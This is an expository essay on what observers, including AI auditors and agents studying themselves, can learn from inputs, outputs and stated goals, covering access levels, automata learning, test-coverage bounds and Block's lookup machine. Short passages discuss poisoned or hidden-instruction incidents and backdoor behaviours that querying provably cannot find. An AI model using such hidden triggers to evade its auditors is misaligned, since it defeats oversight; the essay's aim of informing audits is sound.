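# What an agent can learn about another actor, or about itself, from inputs, outputs and stated goals

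## What the observer sees, and why it sees no more

Black-box study is the investigation of a system through its inputs and outputs, without seeing the mechanism that connects them. The name comes from electrical engineering. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby describes an engineer who faces a sealed box. The engineer can apply any voltages or shocks to its input terminals and watch its output terminals, and has to deduce what he can about the contents. Sometimes the box was real, as when a secret bomb-sight went wrong and somebody had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it for repair or scrap it. Ashby thought the problem extended far beyond engineering. A clinician faces it when testing the speech of a brain-damaged patient, as does a child learning to work a door handle without seeing what links it to the latch.

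Artificial agents face this problem too, and so do people who study them. A regulator questions a chatbot whose maker keeps the design secret. One language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) checks another's work. An agent making a plan has to account for its own behavior next week. In each case, an *observer* studies an *actor*, which can be a person, a program, another AI model, or the observer itself. A *reflection mechanism* is the procedure the observer uses to study the actor and form claims about it.

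### Inputs, outputs and stated goals

One example is a delivery robot in an office building, which a clerk loads with parcels each morning. Its inputs are the labels it scans, its camera images, the doors it finds open or shut and what people say to it. Its outputs are its movements, the parcels it puts down and the short messages on its screen. Its stated goal, written on an instruction sheet, is to take each parcel to the room on the label before noon, stay out of the kitchen and return to the charging dock when done. A visitor who spends a week in the corridor with a notebook and a copy of the sheet has the inputs, the outputs and the stated goal, which is everything an outside observer can have.

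Ashby points out that every real system has indefinitely many possible inputs and outputs, so an orderly investigation has to settle on a list, at least provisionally. The hum of the robot's motor is an output only for a visitor with a microphone. Once the list is chosen, the data always take the form of a dated sequence of input and output states, which Ashby calls the protocol. His mock example concerns a box that has fallen from a flying saucer. At 11.18 the experimenter did nothing and the box hummed at 240 cycles per second; at 11.19 he pushed a switch and the note rose to 480; at 11.20 he hit a button by accident and the box grew 20°C warmer. Fields (2016), in *Building the Observer into the System*, uses this idea to define a black box as a system about which no observer can have more information, hypotheses aside, than a finite list of observed input-output transitions contains.

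Write xₜ for the input at step t and yₜ for the output. The actor's *policy*, π, is the rule that maps what the actor has received so far to what it does next:

yₜ = π(x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

For an actor that behaves partly at random, π gives a probability for each possible output, and the brackets also include the actor's own earlier outputs. They must contain the whole history because the latest input is often not enough. Ashby illustrates this with a 40-centimetre pendulum. An experimenter releases it at 30° and notes its position every quarter-second: 30°, 10°, −24°. When the experimenter releases it from rest at 10°, it is at 3° a quarter-second later, rather than −24°. It takes both position and velocity to determine what comes next. Similarly, the delivery robot turns left at a junction at nine and right at the same junction at eleven, because of a label it scanned some minutes before.

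A policy covers what the robot would do in every situation, including the many that the visitor never sees, but not how the robot does it. An *interior detail* is a fact about how an actor produces its outputs. For example, the robot might store a floor plan and search it for the shortest route, or it might store a table with one turn for each pair of junction and room number. If the two versions would take the same turns everywhere, they have the same policy but different interior details.

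Unlike the notebook, which records what happened, the instruction sheet records what somebody wants or expects to happen. A *stated goal* is one that the observer has heard of from an instruction, a developer or the actor; a *pursued goal* is one that guides the actor's choices. The two may differ if the sheet dates from before a software update or the robot's programmers misread it. Some actors pursue no goal at all in any strong sense. *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (Botelho, Nunes and colleagues, 2015) mentions the thermostat, which one can describe as aiming at a range of temperatures, although lower-level machinery determines what it does.

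What the visitor can learn also depends on who holds the sheet. If the robot scans it every morning, the sheet is one of the robot's inputs, and the visitor can swap in an altered copy and see what changes. If only the visitor has a copy, the visitor can't run that experiment, and the sheet is just something the visitor has been told.

### How much access an observer can have

The visitor in the corridor has *black-box access*, which means they can supply inputs and see outputs but can't see anything inside. *White-box access* lets someone read or change the internals. A robot's internals are its program and memory. An AI model's are its weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its activations, which are the intermediate values it computes on a given input. *Grey-box access* is anything in between.

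Writers define grey-box and white-box access differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses "grey-box" for a partial view of the interior, such as some of a network's activations or the probabilities from which it samples its output. A readout of how strongly the robot leans left or right at each junction would count. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the term for an investigator who has none of the model itself, only the material around it, such as logs, standing instructions and records of the tools it called. The robot's navigation log would count under their definition. They also include the training data in white-box access, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as typically excluded. A reader therefore learns little from the label alone, and it is better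 to ask exactly what the observer had.

Access depends on the investigator as well as the actor, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate with an invented incident. A financial advisory firm uses an AI assistant supplied by another company. Over several weeks the assistant starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and it eventually triggers a transaction that nobody authorised. The cause might be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the store of documents the assistant consults, hostile instructions hidden in text it read, a model update, or a weak check on its power to make payments. The supplier has the model and can test whether the behaviour came from the training data. The firm has the logs, instructions and document store, so it can replay parts of the episode but cannot look into the model. An outside regulator has only the harmful outputs and must rely on behavioural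 tests and stand-in models, so its conclusion deserves much less confidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that real cases divide less neatly, since an investigator may have the weights without the training data, or the logs without the instructions.

Stated goals, such as those on the robot's instruction sheet, belong in a category separate from this scale. The audit paper calls it "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how people developed and deployed a system. An observer with the inputs, outputs and instruction sheet therefore has slightly more than black-box access, but still cannot see inside the system.

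### Why the study stops at visible behaviour

Often the owner of a system refuses to let observers see inside it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of leading AI developers rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Developers who grant more access usually do so under bespoke contracts, on terms that the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues think many details that bear on safety and security are rightly confidential, so they propose that an independent auditor see the secrets and publish conclusions. A contract or a court order can lift the restriction for one observer, and a company that publishes its model's weights lifts much of it for everybody. Experiments can measure how much an observer then gains.

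Suppose the owner does open the box. If the robot runs on a few hundred written rules, the observer can read them and has little left to work out. If a neural network steers it, the observer can read its millions of numbers, but no labels explain what each one does. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list several techniques for examining a model's internals, but note that scale and tooling limit all of them. Written programs can be hard to understand too. In *Computational reflection*, a survey from the late 1980s, Maes warns that once a system can modify itself, reading its program text no longer explains its behaviour, since the program that runs may not be the one on the page.

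Full disclosure doesn't remove this obstacle, which arises only after the internals have been disclosed. It is still contingent, but it depends on the available tools rather than on anyone's permission. Better tools would shrink it, though it is doubtful that they could remove it altogether. Fields observes that opening a laptop reveals sealed components with further components inside them, and that the questioning always stops at parts that remain black boxes. That seems right, but for most purposes it matters little. Someone who wants to know whether the robot searches a floor plan or looks up a table needs to examine the program, but not the physics of the chip that runs it.

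An observer may also choose to ignore a system's internals so that one method works on many kinds of system. Suppose a building manager wants a single way to compare a rule-based robot, a robot that runs on a neural network, and a human courier. Reading rules won't work on the network, and reading weights won't work on the courier, but the manager can compare all three by the labels and corridors they take as input and the deliveries they make. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists this generality as an advantage of black-box audits, which carry over from one model to the next because they don't depend on the model's inner workings. It adds that the results are sure to match how the system would behave in practice, but this holds only for the inputs and the version of the system that the auditor tested.

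The restriction to inputs and outputs would still apply if every robot maker published every blueprint, because inputs and outputs would still be all that robots and couriers share. A general method could include a special module for each kind of actor, such as one for rules and one for networks, but its claims about interiors would then rest on the modules, and it would have none for the next new kind of actor. To stay general, the method ignores information it could have used on any particular actor. An observer who is studying a single robot and has its program has no reason to ignore that information.

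The last reason applies to an agent that studies itself. One might expect such an agent to be exempt, given that the workings are its own. But to run a mechanism is one thing and to receive a description of it is another. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, separates a system's own access to its components from the access an outsider has to them: an engineer may read a configuration file or alter a model's weights while the agent itself represents neither. The delivery robot's camera points at the corridor. Nothing it receives reports the code that steers it. People are in a similar position, as Koch notes. They can describe their goals and strategies fairly well, and have little direct access to the operations by which they recognise a face or produce a grammatical sentence. An agent in this position has to learn about itself from what it received and what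 it did, much as the visitor would, though perhaps with a fuller record. (Whether language models have some inner view of themselves all the same is a question for experiment.)

Disclosure would only partly help here. A designer can give the robot its own source code as another input, which makes it a white-box observer of itself, but it then has the same trouble reading the code as anyone else. Maes names two limits that would remain. A representation never contains complete information about the thing it represents, and some kernel of the system must stay outside what the system can make explicit and modify, or the system could not keep running. The first limit needs qualifying, because a program can hold a full copy of its own source text, but it cannot in general hold a full picture of its own running state, since the picture would be part of that state.

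### Two ways for a system to study itself

"Reflection mechanism" is a general term here, not the name of a single canonical system, and the literature uses "reflection" for several different things. Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023), in *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, cite a definition from computer science in which a reflective system continuously monitors and improves its own behaviour and can set itself new goals. They also give an ethical sense, in which reflection means working towards a well-argued choice between possible actions. Even specialists in programming languages have disagreed about the term. Maes reports that Brian Smith, who designed the reflective language 3-LISP, came to reserve "reflection" for something more demanding and to call Maes's notion "introspection". Two designs show how differently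 a system can arrive at claims about itself.

In programming-language reflection, a running program can obtain a description of its own structure. Many common languages offer a limited form of this, such as letting a Python or Java program look up an object's class or the operations it supports. Maes's stricter definition requires a reflective system to contain structures that represent aspects of itself, with a *causal connection* between those structures and what they represent, so that a change in either produces the corresponding change in the other. In her robot arm example, pushing the arm changes its stored position, and changing the stored position moves the arm. A reflective system has this kind of connection to its own computation.

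The interpreter, the program that executes other programs, has to give each program access to structures that represent it, and has to keep the program and those structures causally connected. In 3-LISP, calling a special "reflective function" moves the computation up one level, to where the interpreter runs. The function receives two extra variables: a list of names with their current values, and a representation of the rest of the computation, which is waiting to resume. Maes gives the example of a function that looks up a name in the list and, if the name has no value, gives it the value 1. Suppose a program divides x by y and uses this function to fetch y. If x is 36 and y is 12, the program returns 3. If y has no value, the function finds that out from the program's own list and supplies 1, so the program returns 36.

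The program in this example inspects itself directly instead of inferring anything. In most of the languages Maes surveys, the self-description is the interpreter running the program, so the description cannot become inaccurate. But somebody has to build the language that way, the method works only on programs in that language, and a program can inspect only what the interpreter exposes. Maes uses a separate term, "meta-level architecture", for environments in which one system can reason about another but not about itself. None of this machinery is any use for a human courier, a trained neural network or a rival's robot.

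By contrast, Botelho and colleagues start with a program that has no description of itself. They divide their agent into an *executor*, which performs a task, an *observer*, which watches the executor, and an *adopter*, which uses the observer's findings. All three share the same sensors. The observer receives both the state of the world, exactly as the executor senses it, and each action the executor takes, but no information about how the executor chose that action.

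The demonstration uses a toy world in which three blocks, A, B and C, can sit on one another or in any of four places on a table. The executor moves one uncovered block at a time until A is on B and B is on C, and the stack can stand anywhere on the table. The executor worked through all 120 possible starting arrangements. For each run, the observer gets a record of the starting state, followed by each action and the state it led to. A state is a list of true statements, such as On(A, B), meaning A is on B, or Clear(C), meaning nothing is on C.

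The observer's algorithms first sort these statements into fixed features of the world, such as "A is a block", which are true in every state of every run, and statements that can change. To find what a move does, the observer compares the states before and after it to see which statements became true and which stopped being true. To find what a move requires, it collects all the states in which the executor made that move and keeps the changeable statements they share. Some particular moves occur only a few times, and the few states collected for them will share some statements by accident. So the observer pools particular moves under a general form, Move(block, from, to), and from the pooled cases it correctly finds that the block must be at the starting place and that nothing may be on top of the block or at the destination.

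To find the goal, the observer turns to the last state of each run. Let Fᵢ be the set of changeable statements that are true at the end of run i. The learned goal G is whatever all the endings have in common:

G = F₁ ∩ F₂ ∩ … ∩ F₁₂₀

This assumes that the executor stops when it has achieved its goal. The result is On(A, B), On(B, C) and Clear(A). It correctly omits the stack's location, because that differed from run to run.

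The observer also looks for patterns in the order of moves. B always went onto C before A went onto B, so the observer records this order as a constraint on any successful run, even though B doesn't have to be on C for A to be moved. Finally, it explains each action by linking its effects to the goal or to later moves that depended on them. In one run, the executor took A off B and set it down on an empty place. According to the observer, this move was useful because it cleared B, which the executor then put on C, and left A where the executor later picked it up. The adopter is only a sketch, but when Botelho and colleagues gave the learned goal and move descriptions to a planning algorithm, the algorithm improved on the executor, which had opened that same run with two moves where one would have done.

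One item in the learned goal, that the top of A is clear, is wrong or at least suspect. The task was to build a stack, and the top of A is clear in every finished stack whether or not anybody wants it clear. Botelho and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest experiments that would separate true goals from mere necessities, but they did not build them. More runs with the same three blocks would not help, because none can end with the stack complete and something on top of A. A test would need a fourth block. The visitor in the corridor can easily make the same mistake about the lift. Every round ends with the parcels in their rooms, the robot at its dock and the lift on the ground floor, but the lift is there only because the dock is on that floor.

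The demonstration also depends on conditions that an observer outside a toy world seldom has. The observer knows when a run has ended and that it succeeded. Every move has the same effects each time, and the sensors miss nothing. Botelho and colleagues list these as simplifications to relax later. They also had to supply an equality sensor and a definition of "different from" by hand. Without these, the observer could not have learned that the block, the starting place and the destination must all be distinct.

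Botelho and colleagues say that, for their purposes, it does not matter whether the agent is really guided by goals. The algorithm returns a goal that would make sense of the behaviour, which does not show that the agent pursued that goal. An executor that searched for its moves and one that followed a stored script could leave identical records, and the observer would then return the same goal for both. Botelho and colleagues leave it to future work to make the observer monitor the agent's internal state too. Without that, the observer inside the agent can learn no more about the executor than an outside observer with the same 120 records and algorithms could.

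## Rebuilding an actor from its inputs and outputs

The observer in Botelho and colleagues' blocks world could use only the runs the executor produced. An observer who can choose the inputs has an advantage. For finite-state machines, a simple class of actors, mathematicians have worked out what such an observer can recover, how much work this takes, and the limits of the method.

### Machines that behave alike

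A finite-state machine is always in one of a finite number of internal conditions, called states. Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996), in *Deterministic Automata*, define such a machine by its set of states, a transition table δ, which gives the next state for each pair of state and input, and an output function F, which gives the output that goes with each state. If the machine is in state sₜ₋₁ and receives input xₜ, then

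sₜ = δ(sₜ₋₁, xₜ) and yₜ = F(sₜ)

The policy π depends on the whole history, but the machine uses its state instead. If two histories lead to the same state, the machine will behave identically after either of them.

A box has one button and one lamp. The lamp is lit whenever the button has been pressed an even number of times, including zero, since the box was switched on. A machine with two states, one with the lamp lit and one with it dark, can do this by changing state at each press. A machine with four states can also do it by counting 0, 1, 2, 3 and returning to 0 on the fourth press, with the lamp lit at 0 and 2. Nobody outside the box could tell the two machines apart, however many times they pressed the button, so the machines are *behaviourally equivalent*.

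Suppose another machine has 51 states. It counts button presses from 0 to 50 and then stays at 50, and its lamp is lit at every even count. It matches the two-state machine exactly for the first 50 presses. On press 51, the two-state machine's lamp goes dark, while the 51-state machine's lamp stays lit and remains lit on every later press.

Two states within a single machine are also called equivalent if every sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from either one. In the four-state machine, counts 0 and 2 are equivalent, as are 1 and 3, and merging each pair produces the two-state machine. Calude and colleagues prove that such merging always gives the smallest machine with the same behaviour, and that any other machine of that size and behaviour differs only in the names of its states. (The 51-state machine is already as small as it can be, because each count is a different number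 of presses away from the point where the lamp sticks.) An observer can therefore try to find one definite machine, the minimal one, though the actor may produce the same behaviour by different means.

### Why no experiment is enough by itself

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proved that an observer who knows nothing about a machine in advance can never be sure of having identified it. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains that for any machine and any finite experiment, even one that uses several copies of the machine, there are other machines that would have given the same results but that some further experiment would distinguish from the original.

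The box shows why. Suppose the longest run in the experiment has 50 presses. Then the 51-state machine would have produced the same record as the two-state machine. An observer who goes on to press the button 1,000 times rules out the 51-state machine, but not a machine with 1,001 states that counts to 1,000 and sticks there. For any machine, a larger one could behave identically for as long as the experiment lasts and differently afterward. As Fields puts it, the transitions that an observer has seen might be the whole transition table of a small machine or part of the table of a larger one. Observation can therefore establish a minimum number of states, but not a maximum.

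Fields stresses that this result still lets observers build models, act on them and use them to design further tests. It only means that they can't assume a model is complete just because it fits everything they have seen so far.

He also concludes that no record can prove that the same system produced all of it. In his example, a Geiger counter reads 3 counts per second. The source might be a piece of cobalt-60 one metre away or a stronger piece of caesium-137 two metres away, and somebody could swap them without changing the readings. Anyone who studies a chatbot over the internet for a month has the same problem, since the provider may have replaced the model halfway through.

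Knowing the actor's maximum number of states helps the observer a good deal. If the actor has at most N states and the observer's hypothesis has h, any difference in their behaviour will show up on some sequence of at most h + N − 2 inputs. To see this, we can pool the states of both machines and group them by their present output. If there is only one group, every state has the same output and the machines are equivalent. Otherwise there are at least two groups, which we split by the outputs that follow one more input, then two more, and so on. Each round must create at least one new group until the sorting finishes, because once a round changes nothing, no later round will either. There are at most h + N states, and there can't be more groups than states, so the sorting finishes within h + N − 2 rounds. If the starting states of the two machines are still in the same group, the machines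 are equivalent.

For the box, h is 2 and N is 51, so the formula gives 51 presses, exactly the number needed to expose the 51-state machine. An observer who knows that the box has at most 51 states can press 51 times and, if the lamp alternates throughout, conclude that the box is equivalent to the two-state machine.

Any real device has a limited number of states because its memory is finite. But a memory of just 100 bits allows about 10³⁰ states, and no one could run a test long enough to cover them all. A useful bound has to come from other knowledge, such as how people build devices of that kind.

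### Learning a machine by asking questions

Moore's result doesn't show how to find a good hypothesis. The standard method is L\*, an algorithm that the computer scientist Dana Angluin published in 1987. It relies on a "teacher" who can answer two types of question. For a *membership query*, the teacher gives the machine's output after a particular sequence of inputs. For an *equivalence query*, the teacher says whether a complete hypothesis is right and, if it is wrong, supplies a *counterexample*, a sequence of inputs on which the hypothesis and the machine give different outputs.

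An observer with black-box access can answer membership queries without help by resetting the machine to its starting state, applying the inputs and looking at the output. The reset matters because, according to Calude and colleagues, work on Moore's experiments found it impossible, in general, to determine a machine's initial state. The inputs that would reveal that state also change it. Opening a new conversation resets a chatbot that keeps no memory between conversations, but there is no comparable way to reset a human colleague.

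L\* stores the answers in an *observation table*. Each row stands for a sequence of inputs the learner has tried, and each column for an ending to add to it. Each entry is the output after the sequence and its ending. If two rows have different entries in any column, their sequences must lead to different states.

On the box, the learner starts with the row "no presses" and a single column, "nothing more". The lamp is lit. The learner then asks about one press, and the lamp is dark. No state found so far has that row, so the table is not yet *closed*, and the learner adds "one press" as a second state. Two presses leave the lamp lit, which matches the row for no presses. Every press now leads to a state the learner already has, so the table is closed and the learner proposes the two-state machine. If the box contains the two-state or the four-state machine, the teacher accepts the proposal.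 The learner has then used three membership queries and one equivalence query.

If the box contains the 51-state machine, the teacher rejects the same proposal and might return 51 presses as the counterexample. The learner adds rows for every count from 0 to 51. The rows for 48 and 50 presses look the same (lamp lit), but one more press turns the lamp off after 48 and leaves it on after 50. The table is therefore not *consistent*, meaning that two rows that look alike lead to rows that don't. The learner repairs this by adding the column "one more press", which separates 50 from 48. That exposes a similar conflict between 47 and 49, so the learner adds another column. It continues until it has separated all 51 states, and so gets from a two-state hypothesis to the correct machine with a single counterexample.

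D'Souza (2020), in *Model Learning*, a set of lecture slides, works through an example with two kinds of input, which shows the learner making more than one mistake. In terms of the box, suppose that it has a red and a blue button, and that the lamp is lit only if the number of red presses and the number of blue presses are both even. The learner first proposes a machine with two states. The teacher's counterexample is blue-blue, which ought to light the lamp and in the hypothesis does not. After adding a column for a further red press, the learner proposes three states. The next counterexample is red-blue-blue, where the hypothesis wrongly has the lamp lit. The learner adds a column for a further blue press and arrives at four states, which the teacher accepts. These are the four rows it ends up with:

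| Presses so far | Nothing more | One more red | One more blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | lit | dark | dark |
| red | dark | lit | dark |
| blue | dark | dark | lit |
| red, blue | dark | dark | dark |

The lamp is dark in three of the four states, so the learner cannot distinguish those three by the current output alone. It tells them apart by what would happen next.

This way of learning is fairly efficient. D'Souza notes that every counterexample adds at least one state, so a machine whose minimal form has n states needs at most n equivalence queries. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) restates Angluin's guarantee that L\* ends with the minimal machine in time polynomial in the size of that machine and the length of the longest counterexample, meaning that the time grows like a fixed power of those two numbers rather than exponentially. Later algorithms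 are faster, but the field still usually works within Angluin's framework, according to *LearnLib 10 Years Later* (2025), a retrospective on a software library for this kind of learning.

It also works on real devices. D'Souza's slides reproduce several cases from Radboud University in the Netherlands. Chalupar and colleagues built a Lego robot to press the keys of a card reader for internet banking, and the four-state machine they learned revealed a security flaw. The machine learned from a newer version of the reader had three states and lacked the flaw. Aarts and colleagues learned the behaviour of bank cards from several countries, using 855 to 1,696 queries per card, and got machines with four to eight states. These machines describe each card's behaviour only at the level of a few types of command. The queries included tests that stood in for a teacher, since none was available.

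### When nobody can confirm the answer

Only someone who already knows how the actor works could answer an equivalence query with certainty. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, acknowledges that even a human expert may be unable to, and proposes random testing instead. The learner draws inputs at random, compares the hypothesis with the actor on each, and treats any disagreement as a counterexample. If they agree on every input drawn, the learner accepts the hypothesis.

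This gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose the hypothesis is wrong on a share ε of inputs, weighted by how often each input turns up. The probability that it passes q independent tests is at most (1 − ε)^q. Since the learner may go through several hypotheses, and each is another chance to accept a bad one, Angluin raises the number of tests each time. The i-th hypothesis has to pass

qᵢ = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

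tests, rounded up, where δ is the overall risk that the learner is prepared to run. To have at most a 5% chance of ending up with a hypothesis that is wrong more than 1% of the time, the learner needs 369 tests for its first hypothesis, 439 for its second and 993 for its tenth. These are affordable numbers, and they don't depend on how complicated the actor is.

The weakness is in the weighting. A combination lock that opens on a single sequence of k symbols from an alphabet of m has m^k possible combinations, and a failed attempt eliminates only the one that was tried. Angluin shows with an imaginary opponent that no method can avoid this. The opponent doesn't choose a combination in advance and answers "still shut" to every attempt as long as at least one untried sequence remains. Any remaining sequence could still be the combination, so in the worst case every method needs m^k − 1 attempts.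 (Her own version uses strings of n binary digits and gives 2ⁿ − 1.) For four decimal digits, that is 9,999 attempts. For ten letters, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ sequences, which would take more than four years to try at a million attempts a second. For a phrase of 20 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences.

With four digits, the lock needs only six states: none, one, two or three digits right so far, open, and wrong. L\* would learn it almost at once from a real teacher, because the first hypothesis would be a lock that never opens and the only possible counterexample is the combination. The algorithm's efficiency therefore depends heavily on the teacher. Random testing won't find that counterexample in any reasonable time, so it will accept the lock that never opens. Accepting it is correct by Angluin's standard,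 since the hypothesis is wrong on only one sequence in m^k, but an observer who cares about what happens when the lock opens will have learned nothing useful.

Partial feedback can greatly reduce the number of attempts an observer needs. If a four-digit lock clicks after each correct digit, a thief needs at most 40 attempts, ten per digit, rather than up to 10,000. Most actors are more like this lock than a silent one, because behaviour that occurs on one input often leaves traces on similar inputs. But an observer can't count on such traces, especially if somebody wanted to hide the behaviour. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant behaviours in a model that provably can't be found with any feasible amount of querying.

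### What a clean test record rules out

Testers often have no hypothesis about the whole machine and just want to know how often an actor does some particular bad thing. The same formula applies. If the actor fails with probability p on each use, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

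The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is one failure in 1,000 uses. If people then use the system a billion times, the test results are consistent with as many as a million failures.

The bound is the failure rate above which the tests would probably have shown a failure. It isn't an estimate of the actual rate, which may well be zero. Tests of this size are nearly useless for detecting much rarer failures. An actor that fails once in a million uses will pass 3,000 trials more than 99% of the time, but will fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion clean trials.

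Even these figures hold only if the trials resemble the eventual uses, which is often doubtful, and if testers recognise a failure when they see one. The trials must also be independent, and 3,000 rewordings of one question are much closer to one trial than to 3,000.

A tester can do better by recording how close each trial came to failure. This is possible with a language model because it samples its output. For each question, it has some probability of producing a given harmful answer, called the question's elicitation probability, even if it never produces that answer during the test. Most questions in a sample will have a tiny elicitation probability, and a few will have a larger one. In wide use, the highest elicitation probability among all the questions people ask is what matters, and it rises as they ask more questions. If it rises at a regular rate, the tester can extrapolate from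 the test to wide use.

Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁹ among 100 questions and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000. The tenfold increase in questions has shrunk the exponent by a third. If that continues, the worst of 10,000 questions will have a probability of 10⁻⁴, the worst of 100,000 about 0.2%, and the worst of a million nearly 2%. The tester would have seen no harmful answers in the first 1,000 trials, but could still warn that one is likely to appear once the model has millions of users. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict floods higher than any on record, gives a reason to expect this sort of regularity. For many distributions, plotting −ln(−ln p) for the highest values against the logarithm of the number of questions gives points close to a straight line. In practice a tester would fit the line to many of the highest values, since two points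 are a poor basis for a forecast.

The method needs the model's output probabilities, because a probability of 10⁻⁹ is far too small to measure by asking the same question repeatedly. Many writers would count this as grey-box rather than black-box access. The tester also has to decide in advance which answers to look for. The extrapolation fails for anything that resembles the silent lock. If one phrase triggers the behaviour and no other phrase has any chance of triggering it, the line through the highest values does not predict the behaviour.

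### Language models as experimenters

L\* follows a fixed procedure that assumes its target is a finite-state machine. A language model that studies another system has to come up with its own hypotheses and tests. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models do this on three types of black box. The first type was short programs that take a list of numbers and return a number. The second was 46 rules that generate strings of letters. The third was an equation from economics for comparing the value of two baskets of goods, and the model had to recover its weights and exponent.

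In the passive condition, OpenAI's GPT-4o received between 2 and 100 randomly chosen examples and had to state the rule. In the active condition, it received 10 examples and then had up to 50 rounds in which it could choose an input to submit, test a prediction, or stop. For the programs and the string rules, another version of GPT-4o compared the stated rule with the true one and graded it. Geng and colleagues compared the results with Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to each possible rule and updates these probabilities after every example.

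With passive examples, GPT-4o at first did better than the Bayesian procedure on the programs and string rules, probably because it could draw on prior knowledge. Its performance levelled off after about 10 examples, while the Bayesian procedure kept improving on all three tasks. The Bayesian procedure had some advantage because Geng and colleagues made sure that the true rule was among those it considered, and an observer of a real actor can rarely be sure of that. Even so, its continued improvement shows that the later examples contained information that GPT-4o didn't use.

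Choosing its own inputs helped GPT-4o on all three tasks. In one case, the rule produced strings with some number of As, the same number of Bs, and twice as many Cs. GPT-4o first assumed that the numbers of As and Bs could vary independently. It tried strings that fit this assumption, and corrected its rule when the black box rejected them. Geng and colleagues had two people examine 20 bad failures from the passive condition for each task. In 17 of the 20 program failures, the model proposed a rule more complicated than the data required. In 16 of the 20 equation failures, it neglected the data or jumped to a vague conclusion.

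Geng and colleagues tested whether active querying helps because it produces better data. They gave the inputs and outputs from GPT-4o's active sessions to a fresh run of GPT-4o as passive examples, and it did worse than the run that had made the queries. They also gave GPT-4o's queries to Meta's Llama 3.3, which did about as well as with random examples, or slightly better, and consistently worse than when it made its own. They conclude that much of the benefit comes from testing one's own hypothesis. That is plausible, since a query that refutes one model's guess may be irrelevant to another's. But the runs given second-hand data also lacked the written analysis that accompanied the queries, which may explain some of the gap. Analysis does seem to matter, since GPT-4o scored 50.8 on the programs when it could reason freely about the data before its queries, and 43.4 when it queried without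 reasoning.

Active querying brought no improvement on an additional task, in which the model had to work out the winning condition of a board game. Geng and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, all released by early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026. The comparison between asking and watching is likely to hold up better, because even a newer model that watches other people press the button a few times each will never see what happens on press 51.

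The grading can penalize a description that predicts every output correctly, and newer models won't remove that problem. For the programs, half of the marks depended on whether the description specified the true program's implementation and handled its variables in the same way, and half on whether it was simple. A model that described the four-state machine when the box contained the two-state one would lose marks, even though the two machines give the same outputs. Geng and colleagues also scored models on their predictions for new inputs. On the programs, the two kinds of score moved together as the rules got harder, but on some of the string rules and equations they did not.

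## Interior details that behaviour does not settle

An observer who had the output for every possible input would know the actor's policy and the smallest machine that implements it. Much about the interior would remain unknown, including what the states are made of and how many there are. The two states of the lamp box might be two positions of a relay, two voltages in a chip, or two positions of a pebble that a clerk moves between trays. The box might instead contain the four-state counter.

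In *A Formal Analysis of the Concept of Behavioral Individuation of Mental States*, Malicki (2021) proves a general version of this for Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. Removing surplus states, as with the four-state counter, reduces any Turing machine to one that behaves the same but has no two equivalent states. Even an observer who sees the whole tape at every step can't tell whether the original machine or the reduced one is running. Malicki concludes that choosing between them requires some independent theory of the actor.

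Behaviour likewise does not determine which algorithm an actor uses or what intermediate conclusions it reaches. Suppose two clerks report that 17 × 24 is 408. One added 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68. The other worked out 20 × 24 = 480 and subtracted 3 × 24 = 72. They would agree on every other product too, and their reports include neither the 340 nor the 480.

Complete knowledge of behaviour is more helpful for finding the cause of a particular output. If the delivery robot stays out of the kitchen on Monday, an observer who knows what it would have done with a different instruction sheet or a drier floor knows which inputs made a difference. But suppose the robot keeps out whenever the sheet forbids the kitchen, and also whenever its camera shows a wet floor. On a day when both are true, the program may check the sheet and never get as far as the floor, or the other way round. The robot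 would move the same way in either case, so the observer can't tell which check kept it out. An observer has the same difficulty telling whether an actor's beliefs about fairness or harm caused a choice, if some other consideration would have led to the same one.

### A machine that looks up its conversation

The philosopher Ned Block used a gap of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue that behaviour can't even settle whether an actor thinks. He was arguing against the view that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

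1. People can type only so much in an hour, so there is a finite number of possible hour-long typed conversations.
2. A large, clever and patient team could in principle list all the conversations in which one party's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, Block has the team answer as his Aunt Bertha would.
3. A very simple machine could use the list. After each remark, it finds the conversations that begin as this one has, picks one at random and types the next sentence.
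4. The machine would therefore reply sensibly to anything that anyone typed.
5. The machine is not intelligent. Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster", since any joke it types is one that a member of the team thought of beforehand.
6. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how the actor produces its replies.

Block supports step 5 with the story of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in the game against the other. Nobody who learned this would take the games as evidence of Jones's talent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but holds that its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows this. That reply works only if the machine's behaviour falls short somewhere, and Block's construction rules this out within the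 hour. After the hour the machine has nothing left to type. Block answers that people also stop responding when they die, and that the team can always prepare for a longer test.

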